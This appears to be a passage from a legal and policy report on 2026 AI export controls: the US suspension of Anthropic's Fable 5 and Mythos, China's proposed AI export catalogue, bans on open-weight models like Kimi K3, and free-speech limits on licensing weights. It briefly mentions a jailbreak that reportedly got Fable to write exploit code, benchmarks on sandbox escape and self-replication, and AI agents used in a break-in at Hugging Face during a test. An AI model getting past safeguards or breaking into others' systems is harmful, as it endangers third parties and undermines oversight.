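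The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions in July, according to National Law Review, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic apparently still could not decide alone who used Mythos, even though the licence requirement had ended.

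### The argument over the jailbreak

The government published neither the letter nor its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the government's reasons, which comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He also said the government used export law only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

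By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It says the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make perfect safeguards.

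Anthropic later acknowledged that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, Fable added almost no risk, and an attacker who lost access to it could have switched to a model that no letter to Anthropic could restrict.

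Anthropic ran these tests itself, and in its two statements it doesn't respond to the claim that it refused to act. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter, so if Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had justified an emergency.

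### Is a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company in writing that it now needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. The bureau used one in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

Export law also covers technology that never leaves the country. If an American engineer shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export". The June letter combined the two rules. Both are well established, but they apply only if the foreign person receives controlled technology. It is very unclear whether someone who types a question into Fable receives any.

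Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights are the easiest part to control under export law, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, including some Anthropic might need to fix a flaw.

The government could also try to control dangerous answers. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for building attack software. That would justify blocking those instructions, but not stopping a student in Brazil from getting help with an essay. To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the factual question in dispute.

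The letter's restriction on all foreign use is its legally weakest part. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese developers doing this.

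That reply has some practical force, but existing rules count against it. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model one. The House of Representatives also seems to have thought the law fell short, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

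One of the rules the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the restriction applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable or Mythos would serve. The department also issued a rule specifically for the weights of advanced closed models. The Harvard essay says the government rescinded it in May 2025, while National Law Review says officials stopped enforcing it but the text is still in force. Even if officials revived it, a rule about weights would not settle whether a prompt is an export.

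In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, defends the government by arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and that, if officials believed foreigners could unlock hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it does not answer the objection that Congress may never have given the department this power.

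Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what the export statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge little to decide.

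Anthropic won a separate case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. In late August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the record offered to justify the government's actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling does not address export law, but it shows that courts can check this kind of power. However, it came six months after the label, whereas Fable was offline for less than three weeks.

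### Approving OpenAI's customers

The government took a quieter approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners. National Law Review says OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers. So during the preview, officials may have been able to block an individual company's access even if OpenAI wanted to sell to it.

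The evidence for this arrangement is thin, and it is unclear what a customer had to show or whether the government relied on any legal power. The limits had ended by August, when GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but it is unclear whether officials formally gave up their say over who could use it. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after seeing a competitor lose two models overnight. A customer that officials turned down would have had very little to challenge, because OpenAI could say that it had chosen other partners.

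### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Officially, American policy was voluntary throughout. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

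Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other trusted partners. The law firm Alston & Bird says the order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the arrangement is, given what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic received the letter even though it had cooperated with the government before release, but a developer might reasonably fear that refusing to cooperate would be worse.

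After the controls ended, Anthropic offered the government more than before, including earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The June jailbreak would score very low for added ability, based on Anthropic's evidence. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users.

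On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By mid-October the force was telling developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

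The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

These commitments could help a company notice that its agents are breaking into other people's systems. They have little to do with who may use a model, and they give an auditor no power to stop a release. The accord also doesn't prevent the government from sending another letter.

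### Bills that would let the government block a model

By early December, members of Congress had proposed several laws to replace these improvised methods, but none had passed. In the table, the top three rows are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the American AI Security Act row on MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and the last row on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

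| Proposal | Who would test a model before release | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Set safety standards and block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every covered model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
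| American AI Security Act | The NSA, within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Generally make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Their description fits what happened to Mythos and GPT-5.6, even though the administration's executive order disclaims licensing.

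Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028.

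The AI Kill Switch Act has bigger gaps. It covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, yet most of the agents in that attack were running on an unreleased model during a test. The bill also applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that requirement would exclude a model as new as Fable was in June.

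### A letter, a promise or a licence

The methods differ most in what the government has to prove, and to whom.

| | Secret letter | Voluntary arrangement | Statutory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | As fast as the company agrees | Weeks or months for a normal review; emergency orders could be much faster |
| Evidence required | None in public | Whatever satisfies officials and the company | Tests, judged against whatever criteria the law sets |
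| Appeal | A lawsuit, which may outlast the order | Almost none for a rejected customer; the company can refuse to take part | Depends on the law, but a judge would have a recorded decision to review |
| Foreign users | Lose access because of their nationality, even inside the US | Officials can leave them off the list without saying so | Wait with everyone else, unless the law treats them differently |

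It makes sense for a government to issue an order by letter in an emergency too urgent for a hearing. A letter is a bad way to make an ordinary decision about a product with hundreds of millions of users, because a mistake affects them all before anyone can challenge the evidence. A law could let the government act quickly and still limit the damage from mistakes by making an emergency order expire within days unless the government backed it with test results.

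Anthropic is an unusual victim of the June order because it supports a legal power to block releases. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to stop a model if outside assessors find it unacceptably dangerous. He wanted the power limited to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

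Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government's action partly fits this description. The action concerned cyberattacks and followed a report from a third party, Amazon. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it was hardly an independent assessor. The government also did not show that it had compared Fable with other models.

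The most serious objection to a blocking power is that officials could abuse it for political reasons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The SAFE AI Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June exemption. Published criteria and independent tests would make it harder to punish a company for its opinions, but a determined official could still interpret an ambiguous result against it.

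People also disagree about who is competent to do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the American AI Security Act, says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Outside testers are further from politics, but they may depend on the companies for access and income. Using both government and outside testers would cost more and take longer, which seems acceptable for the few models that could do serious harm.

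Trump objects that restrictions would slow American companies in a global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

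The competition argument is strongest where customers have a good alternative. Kimi K3, which companies can run on their own machines, appeared about two weeks after Fable came back. A company in Brazil or France that had just lost access to Fable without warning had an obvious reason to prefer Kimi K3. Each time Washington cuts off a hosted model, foreign customers have another reason to switch to models that Washington cannot cut off.

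## Can a state control weights that cross its borders?

A state can control weights fairly well while the only copies belong to companies it can punish. It can require companies to get a licence before sending weights abroad and fine those that don't. Once the weights are public, the state has very little control over where they go, no matter who published them. American export law mostly does not restrict published weights. China has proposed requiring developers to request approval before publishing their most advanced models, though it says it will approve these requests automatically.

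### The exclusion for published technology

US export rules do not cover most technology and software that is available to the public without limits on sharing it. Posting a file on a website open to everyone is enough to meet this standard. The rules can apply when an American developer sends the weights of an unpublished model to a single customer in Vietnam, but they generally stop applying if the developer posts the same weights on Hugging Face, where that customer and everyone else can download them, because the weights then count as published.

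The exclusion for published material is strange in a law meant to keep technology from adversaries, but there are sensible reasons for it. Scientists need to publish research without asking permission, and requiring a licence for something already public would protect nothing. The exclusion suits papers better than weights, because someone who reads a paper still has to do the work it describes, while someone who downloads weights gets a working model.

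The exclusion also gives fully open release an awkward legal advantage over more careful kinds. A developer that vets who can download its weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend for some models, probably cannot call them published, so it would have to check each foreign recipient against the export rules. A developer that lets anyone download the model has no such duty. The checks are now light for most weights, since ordinary technology needs a licence only for certain countries, users and purposes. A stricter rule on weights would make the advantage much larger.

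The government has made exceptions to the exclusion before. Some published encryption software stays under the export rules unless its publisher meets certain conditions. Since 2020 the rules have also covered files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the frame of a gun, even after someone posts them online. Officials could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but would have to defend it in court as a limit on speech.

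### A rule on weights that nobody enforced

The US government has written one export control specifically for weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. Unless an exception applied, a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

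The rule exempted every model whose weights were public, however powerful. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign government that was denied the closed model could download the open one. Each advance in open models would therefore have removed some closed models from control. The rule's drafters judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. That was reasonable in January 2025, when no open model was known to have used enough computing to reach the rule's threshold.

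The AI Diffusion Rule applied to controlled closed weights worldwide, including some produced outside the United States, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. It also covered foreign customers who train a model on rented American machines and then take the weights home. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) describes a presumption that certain cloud services would result in an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which in effect restricted those services for Chinese customers.

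None of this had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department released a new rule, mainly about remote access to chips, that formally rescinds it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department acknowledges in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

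The rescission takes effect when the new rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the expected date, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the rule had not yet appeared. The date makes little difference to developers, who had been disregarding the old rule with the government's approval since May 2025.

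Without the Diffusion Rule, Washington has to rely on general export powers, as it did in its June 2026 letter about Anthropic's hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, that means controlling them while the developer still has the only copy. But the controls exclude published technology, so the developer decides whether they apply by choosing whether to publish the weights.

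### What China proposes to control

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing has long used this catalogue to protect industries in which China is strong. The July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. Beijing has also used the catalogue in disputes with Washington. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

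AI accounts for 23 of the 40 new entries. Six of these would ban exports of the technology and the other 17 would require a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies that China would prohibit from export. They include AI that writes and adapts malicious code, if it passes set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* adds that the benchmarks for this kind of AI cover escaping sandboxes and self-replication. China would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents used in those sensitive settings, and of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. The ban would not cover an ordinary office agent just because it can use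 tools.

The licence requirement would affect many more companies. It covers the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training and use. A model counts as leading if it meets any one of three thresholds. The table draws on ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
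|---|---|---|
| Training used at least 10^26 FLOP | No released model; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses efficient models from developers short of computing power |
| At least two trillion parameters (in practice, weights) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models | A developer can design a model just below the line |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body and accepts many kinds of ranking |

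The first two thresholds give very different results because of how developers now build large models. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, and its name suggests that it uses about 95 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, training took roughly 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is one-fifth of the threshold. If the model used all its weights for every token, training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold. A rule based only on training compute would therefore not cover a model that is well over the limit on size.

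The 10^26 figure also appeared in the Diffusion Rule and in a 2023 Biden executive order. China proposed adopting it a month before the United States formally dropped its own control on weights. This compute threshold may matter more as Chinese developers obtain more computing power. The size threshold already matters. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

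The ranking threshold gives officials the most discretion. ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough, and that the measures include how often people use a model. A cheap, popular model could therefore need a licence even though several private models are more capable. The threshold would also apply to a very good model that its developer kept just below two trillion parameters, which may be why the ministries want it.

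Under other entries, technology for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents would need a licence above certain performance levels, as would AI that helps find software flaws. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would also need a licence. The Straits Times describes this data test and the size threshold as one requirement, but Akin lists them separately, so a model could need a licence under either. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note two exceptions. One covers models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the total, if the developer meets several other conditions. The other covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain.

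### How a Chinese model could leave the country

On open weights, some legal summaries of the announcement describe an exemption for public technology, and others an automatic licence for open-sourcing. Both are right, because the exemption covers technology that is already public and the licence covers first publication. In answers reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry told journalists that AI technology already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A developer publishing restricted technology for the first time would be exporting it, but could use the automatic licence.

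Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so the draft would not cover them even though the model is well over the size threshold. Moonshot's unpublished training code could still need a licence. If Moonshot made an equally large successor after the new catalogue took effect, it would need an automatic licence to publish the weights. According to Akin, the draft offers automatic licences only for restricted technology. Colville reads the prohibited entries as a ban on exporting any listed technology that is not already public, which would rule out releasing it openly.

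Companies can also sell a model abroad in ways that don't involve publishing it. The ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, which leads to different results for the same model:

| How foreigners get the restricted model | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on model technology |
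| As a lightweight version running on their own device | Outside, although the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
| From servers the Chinese company owns abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that normally needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | An export with an automatic licence |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

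The first row is the opposite of the American position in June, when Washington required a licence for foreigners just to use Fable. China's approach makes more sense as export law, but it does little about misuse. A hacker abroad could use a restricted Chinese model through its hosted service without an export licence, and the company's own safeguards would be the only obstacle.

Selling a hosted service would also involve less paperwork than delivering weights. That may encourage more Chinese companies to keep the weights of their best models at home. Alibaba did so with Qwen4-Max in November, though it had other reasons too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check what the customer receives, because a service contract that also provides model files could still involve an export.

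### Registration and the missing procedure

China has not finalised the catalogue, so the proposed bans, licence requirements and exceptions are not yet binding. The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the announcement a consultation draft.

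The announcement did impose one immediate duty. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list, including exports they had started but not completed. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, let someone abroad use technology from China, or pass control of it to a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

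ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, an agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after Chinese reviews. Under the new catalogue, Beijing could treat a similar sale as a technology export, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad. This gives Beijing much more power than it has over a published file, because it may be able to pressure a company's staff and owners.

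Registration has not stopped open releases so far. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). State media had an interest in reassuring developers, but the timing suggests that registration took less than a week.

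It is much less clear how an automatic licence would work. The state-run Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says that exports could proceed once registered. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. The ordinary technology licence would fit an open release badly, because someone who publishes weights has no buyer or contract. Under that licence, a company first asks permission to negotiate with a foreign buyer, which can take 30 working days. After signing a contract, it applies for the export permit, which takes up to 15 more.

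Colville thinks Beijing mainly wants to monitor open releases, but he warns that it could later use the same system to delay, block or channel them. This is the most important effect of the proposal, because requiring every developer of a leading model to report before publishing gives officials a chance to stop the release of a model that worries them. The system also gives developers a reason to publish sooner, since weights released before the catalogue takes effect stay outside it.

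Chinese export controls would let foreign users keep their existing copies but cut off their access to future models. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses face uncertainty over new releases and commercial use. If Beijing blocked the next version of Kimi K3, a company in Mumbai that had already downloaded the current one could keep running it but could not count on improvements.

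### Would an American licence violate free speech?

If the US government required a license to release model weights openly, developers could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

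The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption method in a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In 1999, in Bernstein v. US Department of Justice, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so officials were deciding in advance what scientists could say. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limit on the process and did not provide for court review.

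This case settled much less than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as proof that code is speech. The majority stressed that much software is not expressive and did not decide whether its reasoning covered machine-readable object code. Later in 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling as a precedent. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended in 2003 without the appeals court ruling again on the main question.

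Other courts have agreed that code can be speech but have not given it full protection. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court allowed the order more readily than it would have allowed a restriction on ideas, because the order addressed what the program did when someone ran it.

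Weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program. Nobody writes the individual numbers, hardly anyone can read them, and most people download them to run a model. In these respects they resemble object code. But developers choose what a model learns and how it should respond, and researchers study and share weights as part of their work. For these reasons, a court could protect the publication of weights while still giving the government some power over what the weights do. A technical paper about a model would have much stronger protection than the weights themselves.

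Suppose Congress required a licence to publish any model that, when tested without its safeguards, could give a trained biologist serious help with a pandemic virus. If a court treated publication as speech, it would probably look closely at the licensing procedure. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to prove in court that a film should be banned. The reviewing court also had to rule promptly. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court required less of a permit system that did not regulate the content of speech, but the system still needed clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court.

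The biology law would have its best chance in court if it named the tests, set the score that triggered a refusal and gave officials a short deadline. A few weeks might be too short, since laboratory trials can take months, but an open-ended delay would resemble the system that Bernstein defeated. Current export law would be a poor model, because Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court.

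The government would also have to justify the restriction itself. If a court saw the law as a limit on what weights do, officials would need an important purpose and could not restrict much more speech than that purpose required. Marginal risk would then matter in court as well as in policy. If a Chinese open model already gave the same help, the government would struggle to show that restricting an American developer protected anyone. It could much more easily defend requiring a licence for the first open model with a dangerous ability.

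### Kimi K3 and bans on foreign models

American export law could not have stopped the release of Kimi K3, because Moonshot developed it in China and published the weights there on 27 July. The US government can only try to restrict what happens to the weights once they reach the United States. The White House reportedly prefers bans on specific models to a general restriction on open weights, and industry opposition to such bans has continued into December.

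A ban on a named model would leave thousands of harmless ones alone, but it would have to define what counts as that model. Users of Kimi K3 can fine-tune it, compress it, combine it with another model or distil it into a new one that contains none of its weights. Companies could avoid a ban on only the original file by changing a few weights. If the ban covered everything derived from K3, a company might break the law without knowing it, because K3's name no longer appeared on the version it used.

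The legal tools also restrict different activities. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales of American technology to listed foreign companies, so adding Moonshot would not by itself prevent Americans from using its models. Financial sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot or providing it with services, but it is unclear whether they would prohibit downloading a free file. The president's emergency economic powers exclude "informational materials", an exception that federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has settled whether that exception covers model weights.

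A different Commerce Department power covers information technology supplied from countries that the US treats as adversaries. In June 2024 the department used it to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the US and, after a later date, from updating it. The ban therefore affected even installed copies, because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates. A downloaded AI model still works without updates, though it gradually falls behind newer ones.

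The First Amendment could protect readers and users as well as publishers. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The government's best recent precedent is TikTok v. Garland (2025), in which the court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned. But the court relied heavily on the data TikTok collected about Americans. A model running on a hospital's own machines need not send any data to China, so the government would need a different reason to ban it.

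Existing bans on DeepSeek mostly concern this flow of data. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use soon afterwards, and South Korea temporarily removed its app. These measures could work quite well, because people who lost the app also stopped sending it data. They did not affect the weights, and American cloud companies were already offering the R1 model on their own servers in January.

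### What a ban could reach

A government has the most power over its own purchases. It can ban its staff from running Kimi K3 and require suppliers to keep the model out of products they sell to the state. This is a sensible way to protect defence and tax systems from a model that officials don't trust, and nobody has to search private computers. Contractors would still need to know which model each of their suppliers used, and a fine-tuned version might not carry the original name.

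Cloud companies are the next easiest target for controls on a model as large as K3, since few businesses have the hardware to run it themselves. But businesses could still use foreign clouds unless Washington could pressure the owners, and a company with enough chips could run the model itself.

Download sites seem the obvious place to stop a model because so many people use the same few. Hugging Face is an American company, and Nvidia is buying it. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove K3 or block American visitors from the page. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models and would probably resist. But it needs export licences for its most advanced chips, which gives the government leverage it did not have when Hugging Face was independent.

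The order would be easy to carry out for the original page but much harder for copies. A site can calculate a short code from a file and block every upload with the same code, but changing a single weight changes the code. To find altered versions, Hugging Face would have to compare the weights or test how uploaded models behave. It would then have to decide how much a model must change before it stops being K3. It would remove some legitimate work by mistake and still miss some copies.

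Sites outside the United States could keep distributing the weights. ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba, also hosts open weights, and individuals can share files directly with each other. Internet users in China have been unable to reach Hugging Face normally since 2023, but many developers there get its models from mirrors, which are websites that host copies of its files. Blocking the main site is therefore not enough to cut off access, though a determined government might still succeed, since Beijing appears to tolerate the mirrors.

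A ban also cannot recall copies that people already have. By early December, Americans had been able to download K3 for more than four months. At one byte per weight, the file takes about six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have. Someone who expected a ban could save a copy overnight and keep it on a few hard drives. The government could make it illegal to use that copy, but it would have to find the copy to enforce the law.

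How much this matters depends on the ban's purpose. If Washington fears that K3 contains hidden weaknesses that could damage a power company, banning its use in power companies would largely work, because those companies would generally obey. If Washington wants to punish Moonshot for allegedly copying Anthropic's model, a ban can reduce Moonshot's American sales. If it fears that criminals will use K3 for hacking, a ban would mostly affect people who were never going to use it that way. It could also take the model away from defenders, who sometimes need a Chinese open model, as Hugging Face did in July.

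To prevent criminals from getting a future Chinese model, a government would have to act before the developer published it. The US government has no direct power to do that, but the Chinese government could if it finalised the catalogue and were willing to refuse a licence.

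## Which laws apply when one model is offered in many countries?

Usually several laws apply at once, and where people use the model matters more than where the developer is based. Export law governs what a company sends out of a country, while market and consumer laws govern what it offers to people inside one. The European Union or California can therefore set duties for a developer in Hangzhou. Enforcing those duties is much harder than setting them, particularly when people have already copied the model file.

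### How a law reaches a developer abroad

The EU's main test is whether someone has placed a product on its market. A toy maker in Vietnam has to meet European safety rules if it sells toys in Spain, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats models in much the same way. The Act binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

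A law can also apply because of a system's effects on residents. The AI Act covers a company outside the EU that uses an AI system if the output is used in the EU. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that this rule is mainly meant to stop firms from running a system through a foreign subsidiary and importing the results. AB 2013, a California law on training data, applies when a developer makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they pay.

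Legislators use thresholds for company size and training computation to limit the heaviest duties to a few developers, but meeting those thresholds does not give a state jurisdiction over a foreign company. A California court would still have to find that the company had enough contact with California. This is easy to show if the company has paying customers there, and much harder if it only posted a model file on a foreign website.

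### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

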